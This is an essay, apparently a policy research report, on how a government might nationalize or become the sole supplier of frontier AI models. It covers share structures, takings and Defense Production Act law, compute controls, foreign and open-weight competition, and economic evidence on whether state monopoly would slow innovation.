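The government could own half of every large American developer, but it would not be allowed to run them as one company, because the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing firms to coordinate how they compete. The commission would also have a legal duty to promote competition, but the companies might not compete as hard as before. An owner of half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic gains nothing when one takes a customer from the other, and loses money if the company that wins the customer cuts its price to do so. The fund would therefore earn more if the companies did not compete.

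Sanders's bill for a sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law. Congress had not passed it by December.

#### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's 5%

On June 5 Trump told reporters that the American public could become a partner in the big AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the size of the stakes was unclear, but that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Under the plan they discussed, OpenAI would donate shares and get at most goodwill in return, whereas Intel got money for its shares.

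Altman had also talked to Senator Sanders, and Fortune (2026) reported that Altman favoured public ownership of shares but could not support 50%. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the whole idea and warned that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporate and government power.

The heads of the AI companies learned from Trump's remarks to the press that he planned to meet with them, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* that Trump said on June 10 the meeting would include "the top 12 or 15 executives". The administration had not decided what to do with any shares it got. The commerce secretary wanted a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's savings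 accounts for children, according to Fortune.

A more definite proposal from OpenAI, which became public on July 2, would have every leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a single public fund. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) compares the fund to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Congress would probably have to approve the plan. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, and Axios described the talks with the Trump administration as very preliminary. The two sides had announced no agreement by December.

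Critics of the plan worry more about AI companies' influence on government than about government control of the companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. A government with that stake would profit if the company grew. Kalash points out that it may also be less willing to investigate the company or enforce competition law against it. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies' aim is protection from regulation and competition. The objection is stronger for a sole state supplier, because the government would own the whole firm and have no rival developer to compare it with.

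#### Taking over failed labs

In August, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the government should take full ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic, and keep their products available to the public, if investors decide that the companies cannot make a profit. They think investors could well decide this, given how quickly models lose their value and how hard developers compete on price.

Schneier and Sanders's plan would divide each company in two. Congress would oversee research and product development, as it does for the national laboratories. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated charges. They also expect public labs to avoid some of the duplicate training runs that competing companies pay for, a saving similar to the one in the natural-monopoly argument. However, they don't propose a monopoly, since Google and other private developers could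 keep operating. The two nationalized labs would be government agencies, not state-owned firms.

A government takeover would be expensive. Schneier and Sanders mention that Congress already manages a research budget of $200 billion a year. Anthropic's operating expenses, at their third-quarter rate, come to $70 billion a year, more than a third of that budget. Anthropic's customers now pay almost all of this. But the government would take over only after investors had given up on the company. Revenue would probably be falling short by then, and either taxpayers would have to cover the difference or the lab would have to shrink.

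Schneier and Sanders would also bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service. They accept that some who object would leave, which is the loss The Cairo Review warns of in China. How many would leave depends on whether the remaining private labs could still afford much higher salaries after a crash.

Their condition had not been met by December. Anthropic had ample reserves and had sold shares to the public in November. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published on November 2, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize the AI companies without waiting for a crash and to pay their owners next to nothing.

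#### Direction without shares

While these proposals stalled, the government influenced developers through its existing powers. A June executive order invited them to give officials access to new models up to 30 days before release. This was voluntary, but The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects it. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. It also restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after officials heard of a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could restore the model only after the government lifted export controls.

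The government owned no shares in either company at the time. The Cairo Review predicts that American developers will become more like defence contractors, with private owners, classified work and a duty to put the government first in a crisis. It says a formal takeover is unlikely without a shock such as a major cyberattack or a military crisis.

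## How could a government become the only supplier?

A government that wants to be the only supplier of frontier models has to gain control of a developer that can make them, and it has to stop everyone else from supplying them. No government has tried to do either with a leading developer, so the evidence comes from law, company filings and takeovers in older industries. Most of this evidence is American, because American companies make most of the leading models and American law protects their owners well.

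### Buying a developer

The simplest route to ownership is to buy a company at its market value. Anthropic is easier to price than OpenAI because its shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026. Before the public offering it put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The offering and a private sale alongside it brought in about $117 billion after costs, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports. At the offer price of $83, that means roughly 1.4 billion new shares. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, so the whole company was worth about

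18.4 billion × $88.91 ≈ $1.6 trillion

According to Fortune, the shares were about 45% above the offer price by December 4, which would raise the figure to about $2.2 trillion. Buyers of whole companies also usually pay a premium, often 20% to 40%, to persuade enough shareholders to sell. OpenAI was valued at about $852 billion in March. Even at the lower November price and with no premium, buying both companies would cost about $2.5 trillion, more than a third of what the US federal government spends in a year.

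The government would get some of this back by acquiring Anthropic's cash, which was about $131 billion in October, before the share sale. But it would also take on the company's bills. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. If customers left after a takeover, taxpayers would have to pay for idle data centres.

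Buying every share on the market would not give the government control of Anthropic. The company's October filing divides its stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
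| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees | No | Only on specified protections |

Suppose the government bought all the Class A shares, including the founders' own, and all the Class N shares, which become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. It would have the right to nearly all the profits but only 49.9% of the votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic could issue more Class A shares without reducing the founders' majority. The trust and the founders would still choose every director between them. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

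The founders could lose this control. If most of them cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and a government with most of the Class A shares would win the vote. The Class F share also disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even then, the trust would choose most of the board. A friendly purchase would therefore need the founders' consent and probably the trust's, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

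Anthropic's rivals have similar defences. The founders of Google and Meta hold most of the votes in those companies, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own to buy, so the government would have to persuade Google to sell it.

### Taking a developer by law

Congress could get around these voting rules by authorizing a compulsory purchase. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, which courts normally measure by market value. Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so most of the argument would be about the price.

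The government could take only the assets it needed, such as the weights, the code and the data-centre leases. The Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government might owe a great deal even for copying the weights if that ruined their commercial value. It could also take the founders' Class F share, which a court would find very hard to price because it gives the founders control over almost every decision but no income.

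The president probably could not do any of this alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies would have kept ownership while the government ran the mills. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. Under Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, the president's power is strongest with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes.

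When Truman seized the steel mills, Congress had already given the president some power to requisition property, in Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Truman's lawyers told the Court that the Title II procedure was too slow. Title II lapsed on June 30, 1953 (Nicastro 2024, testimony to Congress). Some narrower powers survive in other laws. The military draft law, for example, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for military goods, but no court has decided whether a data centre counts as such a plant.

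The parts of the Defense Production Act still in force allow the government to give companies orders but not to take them over. Lawyers disagree about how far such orders can go. The question became urgent on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which did not allow the military to use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between several demands the government might make under Title I, the Act's main power of compulsion.

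Under the Defense Production Act, the government can clearly require a company to fill government orders before any others. It uses this power regularly, including for software, and could use it to get faster access to the same Claude that other customers buy. The Act also allows the president to make a company accept a contract, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. It might cover a demand for Claude without the contractual limits, if a court considered this the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell that product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply.

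An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and some lawyers argue that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model outputs. Rozenshtein thinks an AI company would probably obey under protest and go straight to court, since disobedience carries criminal penalties. But he notes that a threat can change a company's behaviour before any court rules on it.

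The government apparently dropped this threat within days. It then designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, which Lawfare calls a more dramatic step. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. American developers can therefore resist the government in court, but a law from Congress would be much harder to fight than a Pentagon order.

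The Act's future was also uncertain in 2026. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration was still using it in October to increase fuel production. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend the Act by five years. The bill would restrict the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

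The Act also has a fund for financial aid to industry, but it is far too small to buy a frontier developer. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion under the Act for 2027, which would buy less than 2% of Anthropic, and most of the money is for things such as minerals, chemicals and missiles.

### Rescue, a new firm or a merger

A failing developer would cost the government much less to buy than a healthy one. When General Motors failed in 2009, the US Treasury put in about $50 billion and got roughly 61% of a new company that took over the good assets. The old shareholders lost nearly everything. A bankruptcy court could similarly cancel Anthropic's special shares and the voting rights attached to them.

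The government would have competitors for a failed laboratory. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and supply its compute. Broadcom, which supplies equipment to Anthropic and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to Zinner. These companies might prefer to take the weights and staff themselves. Congress could prevent this by transferring the assets first and settling the price later. It did this in 1976, when it moved the lines of bankrupt railroads to Conrail, a new government-backed company. Penn Central, the largest of these railroads, did not settle its claim until 1981, for about $2.1 billion.

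A government could also start its own developer and avoid dealing with the owners of existing ones. In the United States this would need a law, because the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 forbids federal agencies to establish or acquire a corporation to act for them unless Congress specifically authorizes it. The rapid rise of xAI suggests that a newcomer with enough money and chips can catch up. A state-owned firm also need not be limited to civil-service salaries. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, pays its chief executive millions of dollars a year.

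A new state-owned firm would start without the paying customers who cover most of Anthropic's costs. The government could order its own departments to buy from the firm, but they could not replace Anthropic's customers around the world. The firm would also have to hire researchers from the developers it hoped to overtake.

Several laboratories could merge into one company. The US government encouraged something similar in radio in 1919, when the Navy persuaded General Electric not to sell important equipment to the British-owned Marconi company. General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought Marconi's American business and pooled its patents with those of other large companies. RCA stayed privately owned, but the government got a strong American supplier without paying for it.

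Competition law would normally be an obstacle to a merger between the leading AI developers. But Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows voluntary agreements between companies that might otherwise break antitrust law, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists this power among the permanent sections, which do not expire with the rest of the Act. Companies could use such an agreement to share research or compute, but a full merger under state ownership would need a new law.

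*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists ways a US national project might bring in private developers, including legal compulsion and incentives such as help with security, more compute, payment and patriotism. The paper leaves open whether the project should be one organization or several. A government that owned several laboratories could let them try different approaches.

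### Control without ownership

Most governments would probably try less expensive kinds of control before buying a company. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move through three stages of soft nationalization and consider a takeover only if those stages fail or a crisis occurs. The table lists what officials could gain at each stage, with examples from other American industries.

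| Stage | What officials gain | Example from another industry | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on training runs, tests of new models, inspectors on site | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants | All business decisions |
| Conditional permission | A veto over large training runs, releases, risky customers or publication of weights | Approval of new medicines | The choice of what to develop |
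| Operational integration | Classified work, first call on compute, and sometimes board seats | Defence contractors | Profits, most appointments and the right to leave the business |

The United States has gone furthest with visibility. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their training and safety tests. President Trump later revoked that order, but companies still give officials early access to models. The government's temporary restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 came close to conditional permission. Operational integration would go further, placing selected models in secure facilities and letting officials direct how a company uses its capacity.

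Governments have other ways to increase their influence. They can require security clearances for researchers, restrict their travel, or classify their results. They can make companies vet their customers, protect model weights from spies, or install a switch that lets officials turn off a dangerous model. They can also take a small stake with veto rights, or impose a special tax on profits. Officials could combine these measures, and each has some precedent in industries such as defence and nuclear power.

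The Cairo Review describes four events that could make Washington want more control. A model might become dangerously good at hacking or biology. Officials might learn of a major training run too late. The armed forces might come to depend on a private model, or China might make a sudden breakthrough. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI that far exceeds human ability. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning.

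If a government can get all this by regulation, it needs a reason to pay for ownership as well. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership as the right to make decisions that a contract leaves open. This right matters in AI because nobody can write rules in advance for every new ability of a model. A regulator can forbid a release, but it will struggle to make reluctant managers pursue a line of research with energy and imagination. An owner can replace those managers, merge laboratories, take the profits, and keep its laboratories from challenging government policy in court, which Anthropic did.

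These advantages are small for a government that mainly wants to see new models early or stop a few dangerous uses. Ownership would also make the government responsible for the company's losses and everyday decisions.

Conditional permission could also make it cheaper for the government to buy a developer. If developers needed a licence to train a frontier model, officials could license only one firm. That firm's investors would know that the government could withdraw the licence, and might sell for much less than they would have accepted when no licence was needed. But if the government used the licence to push down the price before a compulsory purchase, a court might add the lost value back.

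### Shutting out domestic rivals

After gaining control of one developer, a government would have to deal with the others. For example, Britain's Parliament authorized the Post Office to buy out the private telegraph companies in 1868 and gave it a monopoly a year later. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone counted as a telegraph, which extended the monopoly to a device invented after the law was passed. A law that reserved "frontier models" to the state could expand in the same way.

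In the United States, shareholders in the excluded companies would demand compensation, and their claims could total trillions of dollars. They might get nothing if Congress only banned frontier training, since in Mugler v. Kansas (1887) the Supreme Court allowed Kansas to prohibit alcohol without paying brewers for their losses. A government that banned private models and sold its own would have a weaker case than Kansas, which did not brew beer itself.

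A licensing law would also need a way to catch people who ignored it. Compute is the most practical thing to control because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which a few companies make and install in large buildings that use a lot of power. The US government could order manufacturers to sell advanced chips only to approved buyers, and order cloud companies to refuse training runs above a certain size. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few orders could cover most of it. Cloud companies already play some of this role. According to The Cairo Review, public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the possible problem with Fable 5.

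The Defense Production Act might already allow the government to become the only supplier without owning a developer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the president could use the Act's allocation power to monopolize the compute needed for frontier training. Other developers would keep their shareholders but could not train new frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible without approval from Congress or the courts.

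Chips fit the Act better than models do. To control a material under Title I, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. AI chips are scarce, and they resemble the steel and copper that the government rationed in the 1950s. A court might still doubt that Congress intended a wartime rationing power to be used to close down a whole civilian industry.

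If the orders covered only new chips, rivals could keep using the ones they have. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If it got no more chips while the world total doubled every year, its share would fall to about 12% after one year and 3% after three. It would fall well behind the state's supplier, but it could still train models about as large as today's. To exclude rivals quickly, the government would have to cover existing data centres too. This would be easier to do to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute, than to Google, which owns its own.

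The state could not simply close these data centres, because hospitals, banks and laboratories use them too. Officials would need to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Companies could report what they run, and inspectors could check their records. Barnett and Scher suggest further research on whether officials could also detect a training run from a data centre's power use.

Better training methods would create another gap. President Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and xAI used about five times that for Grok 4. Suppose a law forbade private training above 10²⁶ operations, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After three years, a private company could legally train a model that would have taken 27 times the limit at the start, more than five times what Grok 4 took. The government could lower the limit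 every year, but it would then have to police many more ordinary training runs.

Private companies can also save pre-training compute by improving an existing model through post-training or letting it work longer on each question. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, and relied more on post-training. A limit on the size of one training run would not cover much of this work. The paper also mentions that DeepSeek reported a training cost of less than $6 million for its R1 model. That sum leaves out earlier research, salaries and chip purchases, so a newcomer could not match DeepSeek for $6 million. Still, the final run was cheap enough to fall outside many kinds of control.

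Finally, when a supplier sells access to its model, competitors can collect the model's answers to many questions and train a smaller model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The state firm could forbid this and watch for suspicious customers, but it could not watch every customer closely without making the service slow and unpleasant to use.

### Models that are already public

Open-weight models pose a different problem because their developers have already released the weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a state that holds a model's weights can use it without fear that the vendor will withdraw it. The same is true of companies, universities and private citizens. Thousands of them have copies of the best-known models, and a government could not find and delete every copy.

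Controlling compute would help a government restrict the largest models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes at least nine of them, and few people own that many. A government could also forbid cloud companies from running the model for their customers, and most large businesses would obey because they fear fines and lawsuits. But chip controls would hardly affect smaller models, which run on a good laptop.

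Models that people had downloaded before a ban would also fall behind the state supplier's newest one. Users could narrow the gap with further training, but closing it completely would take a great deal of compute. If no one published better weights, competition from the downloaded models would weaken within a few years. But the US government would have no power to stop a Chinese developer from publishing better weights.

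### Foreign models and departing staff

A government can block foreign companies more easily than it can block foreign model files. American officials can already ban technology from countries such as China and Russia on security grounds, and in 2024 they used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The power does not cover suppliers in friendly countries. Congress would probably have to pass another law to keep out France's Mistral AI, and that law could break trade agreements and provoke retaliation against American companies abroad.

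Even a clear law may not be enough to make the government the only supplier. In 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly put off enforcing it, and Americans kept using the app. A government monopoly on AI would need presidents willing to enforce it for years, including against products that voters liked.

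People could use a VPN to reach foreign websites, and an American company could use a foreign model in its London office. Governments could punish large companies for this, but individuals would be harder to catch. The Cairo Review warns that when Washington intervenes more in model releases, Chinese open-source models become more attractive to users who want a dependable supplier. A strict monopoly would further increase demand for them.

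The United States could try to weaken foreign developers by refusing to sell them chips. This might work in allied countries that depend on American chip designs, though it would damage the alliance. It would work less well against China, where Huawei makes its own chips and smugglers bring in others. Members of an alliance that shared one supplier would have to agree on common import rules and trust each other to enforce them and to share access to the models in a crisis.

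Most other countries would have a harder time than the United States. France or India could not slow American developers down by stopping Nvidia from selling them chips.

Staff who leave are the remaining source of competition. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and a takeover would give many researchers a reason to leave. The Thirteenth Amendment bars the US government from forcing them to stay. The government could instead offer them more money, classify their work, or restrict which jobs they take next. Since the nineteenth century, California, where most of the leading laboratories are, has refused to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, but a federal law could override this.

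If the government controlled compute, departing staff could not train a frontier model in the country because they would lack the chips. But they could take their knowledge abroad. Barnett and Scher say that developers protect their technical secrets poorly and that these secrets readily cross borders. A few people can remember the ideas behind a better training method without taking any files.

The closest American precedent combined all these controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it. It also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it. The monopoly on fissile material lasted until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, but secrecy did not protect America's lead for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies such as the physicist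 Klaus Fuchs. Compute is bulky and hard to make, like enriched uranium, while model weights and training methods are as easy to carry as the atomic secrets were.

### Which conditions are hardest to meet

To become the sole supplier in the United States, the government would need a law that authorized the takeover and excluded private rivals. It would also need control of existing data centres as well as new chips, and researchers willing to work for the state. Foreign models would have to be either much worse than the government's or out of reach for most customers. These conditions would all have to last through several elections.

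A government that believed its survival was at stake could pay even $2.5 trillion, and a market crash or a smaller target would reduce the price. A serious attack or a military emergency might persuade Congress to pass the law within weeks. The voting rules that protect Anthropic from an ordinary buyer would not protect it from such a law.

Foreign models and published weights would be the hardest to control, because American law does not bind the people who make them. Keeping the best researchers would be the next hardest, because Congress can transfer a company's property to the state but cannot make its employees want to work there. Domestic rivals that need large data centres would probably be the easiest to exclude, though officials would still have to keep up with improvements in training methods.

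A government could therefore become the only lawful supplier of the best models to large organizations in its own country. It would be much less successful at making everyone use them, because small firms and individuals could still use open-weight models, and companies with offices abroad could use foreign ones. These alternatives would offer less competition the further they were behind the state's best model.

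## Would innovation slow down?

A sole state supplier could give its researchers more compute than any one developer has now, but they would have no domestic rival to learn from or keep up with. Evidence from economic theory, Chinese industrial firms, an American telephone monopoly and a wartime weapons programme suggests that progress would probably slow where it depends on finding new ideas. Progress might speed up for a while where researchers already know what to do and mainly need more chips.

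### Why a monopolist may wait

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces one the monopolist already sells. Suppose a monopolist's current model would earn $10 billion over the next few years and a better one would earn $14 billion. The monopolist would gain only $4 billion by switching, while a newcomer that won the whole market with the better model would gain $14 billion. If the better model costs $6 billion to develop, only the newcomer would profit from building it.

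Too much competition can also slow innovation. Schneier and Sanders note that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so its developer has little time to earn back the cost of training. A monopolist could sell the same model for longer and be more likely to recover that cost. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that British industries patented most when competition was moderate. A monopoly faces the least competition, while a market with a handful of strong developers may well be near that middle level.

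A state-owned monopolist wouldn't have to follow Arrow's arithmetic, because ministers could order the $6 billion model for the country's benefit even if the firm would not benefit. But they would first have to know that a better model was possible and roughly what it should cost. Most buyers learn this from competing products, and foreign developers would still provide some of that information.

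The state would also cover the firm's failures. A private developer whose models fall behind eventually runs out of money, but a state-owned firm can usually expect help. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. The Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF (2019) gives it as the reason state-owned firms are less innovative than private ones.

The same protection lets a laboratory pursue work that takes years to succeed. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that gets much of its money from government, began supporting Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest in them. That work led to today's AI. But a minister deciding whether to keep funding an unsuccessful project has to guess whether it is slow or bad, and Hinton's might well have looked bad. If researchers can turn to several funders, their work can continue as long as one of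 them guesses right.

### Who gains from an improvement

Ownership can affect innovation even if the number of suppliers stays the same. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) considered a government that can either employ a manager to run a service, such as a prison, or pay a private contractor to run it. As in Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership, the prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

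The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society, B, and the cost of running the service, C, are then

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the starting values, c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the quality lost by saving it, and β(i) is the gain from better quality, minus the cost of providing it. The effort costs e + i. A prime marks the extra gain or loss from one more unit of effort, and people add effort until the extra gain to them equals its cost of 1.

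| Who decides | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Government employee | ½λ[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | ½λβ′(i) = 1 |

A private contractor can cut costs without approval, keeps the whole saving, and ignores the lost quality. To earn money from better quality, the contractor must negotiate a higher price with the government, and in the model they split the gain equally. A government employee needs approval for both kinds of change. The government could also replace the employee and still get part of the gain, so the employee can bargain only over the remaining fraction, λ. This fraction is 1 for someone irreplaceable and 0 for someone whose ideas anyone could carry out.

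To illustrate the size of these effects with invented numbers, let β(i) = 20√i and c(e) = 20√e, in millions of dollars, and let λ be one half. The best quality improvement for society is worth $200 million, but the contractor makes one worth $100 million and the employee makes one worth $50 million. The contractor also cuts costs by $200 million, regardless of how much quality this destroys. With these numbers, private ownership is better overall unless each dollar saved destroys more than about 63 cents' worth of quality.

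For a model developer, β(i) would be the gain from a more capable model. The hidden damage b(e) might come from shortening the tests before a release or quietly running a cheaper version under the same name. Hart and colleagues favour private companies for designing weapons, because innovation matters a lot and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. They favour public control of the armed forces, because a private owner could threaten to withhold them in an emergency. A frontier model resembles both. A contract can require a certain score on a programming test, but it can hardly specify how the model should behave in situations nobody has foreseen.

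The best AI researchers are also very hard to replace, so their λ may be close to 1. In that case they would have almost as much reason to improve a state-owned model as a private contractor would. But this incentive depends on their being able to bargain for their share, which the civil-service pay that Schneier and Sanders propose would prevent. Some would then leave for a foreign developer.

The prison model leaves out competition, since the government is the only customer. AI developers have millions of customers, many of whom can compare models and switch. Hart and colleagues show that if customers can judge quality and suppliers compete perfectly, private suppliers have exactly the right incentives, because each loses money when its quality falls. They also warn against confusing ownership with competition. Creating a sole state supplier would both change ownership and end competition,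 and the loss of competition could easily matter more.

### Five bets or one

Competing laboratories also make separate bets on how to improve AI. Suppose five of them are trying to solve the same problem, each with a 30% chance of success, and their chances are independent. All five fail with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

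A single project that replaced all five would need more than an 83% chance of success to improve on this. With five times the money, it would have to be almost three times as likely to succeed as one of the original laboratories.

But the five laboratories' chances of success are not fully independent. All the leading developers build on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and people who change jobs take ideas with them. If laboratories that use the same method succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how many different methods they use, not on how many laboratories there are.

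| Different methods among the five laboratories | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 30% |

If the five laboratories are trying only two methods, a single project needs to beat only a 51% chance of success. It is hard to say how many methods today's developers are trying, because they keep their most promising research secret. They copy each other's successes quickly, though. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Copying makes the laboratories' later attempts less independent, but it also lets the whole industry soon benefit from one laboratory's success.

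A single organization could also make five bets by setting up five teams. If the teams were as independent as the laboratories, the chance of success would again be 83%, and managers could move computer chips from a failing team to a promising one, which separate companies can't do. But managers might choose a favourite too early. In 1986 the US Department of Energy, short of money, shut down a $372 million fusion machine in California almost as soon as it was finished, and put most of its fusion money into a different design, the tokamak. No other American funder could find out whether the machine would have worked.

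### What a merged laboratory would gain

The clearest gain from merging laboratories is compute. If five equal laboratories merged, the combined laboratory would have five times the compute of each one. At the rate Korinek and Vipra cited, a tripling every year, compute takes about 18 months to grow that much. The merged laboratory would keep this head start as long as its budget kept growing as fast as before. But if the lack of rivals slowed progress by a fifth, it would lose the head start in seven or eight years, and if progress slowed by half, it would lose it in three years.

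Researchers in a merged laboratory could read all of each other's results. Companies seldom publish failed experiments, so their competitors probably repeat many of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the West's efforts to build AI that matches human abilities, weighs the gain from pooled compute against the harm from more bureaucracy and less innovation. It reaches no firm view on which would be larger.

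Supporters of a single project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its leaders could not tell which way of making the explosive material would work, so they paid for several at once. They built plants for three methods of enriching uranium in Tennessee and reactors for making plutonium in Washington state. None of the enrichment plants worked well enough alone, so in 1945 engineers ran uranium through them in sequence. Its scientists also worked on two bomb designs. When they found in 1944 that the simpler one would not work with plutonium, a group was already studying the other.

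The Manhattan Project shows that one government programme can pursue several approaches at once, but it did so by accepting much duplicated work. A sole supplier of AI that cut duplicate research to save money would pursue fewer approaches. The project's leaders also had a clear goal, a huge budget and a feared foreign rival, and they relied on private companies such as DuPont to build and run the plants. A supplier of AI models would have to keep improving a product for decades, with no agreed end point.

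### What happened when China sold state firms

The most direct evidence on ownership and innovation comes from Chinese industry. Between 1996 and 2005 the government privatized a large part of its state sector, mainly to make it more efficient, so economists can compare the same firms under state and private ownership.

Fang, Lerner and Wu (2016) found in *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation* that firms' stock of patents was 200% to 300% larger in the five years after privatization than in the five years before. The increase was much greater in cities where judges, lawyers and executives rated patent protection highly. This fits the idea that private owners invest in research when they expect to keep the rewards. Other inventors also cited private firms' patents more often than state firms', so the extra patents were probably not all trivial.

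However, patenting was growing throughout China. Total applications rose by about 19% a year between 1995 and 2005, or nearly 140% over five years. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Privatization of SOEs and its innovation performance*, tried to remove this trend by matching 15,674 privatized firms with similar firms that the state kept. They found the opposite result, with privatized firms applying for about 0.1 fewer patents a year than the matched firms. The average quality of their patents did not change significantly.

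The fall was clearest in regions with poorly developed markets and among firms that had to pay a lot for credit. State ownership may have helped these firms by making up for missing banks and investors. Wu and Sun found no significant effect in regions with well-developed markets, where conditions are closer to those an American AI developer faces.

Their result is not very secure either. When they used a statistical method designed for counts with many zeros, the estimates stayed negative but were no longer statistically significant. A Tsinghua University institute that studies state-owned firms paid for the work. Fewer than 5% of the state firms had ever applied for an invention patent, so most of the evidence comes from factories that did little research under any owner.

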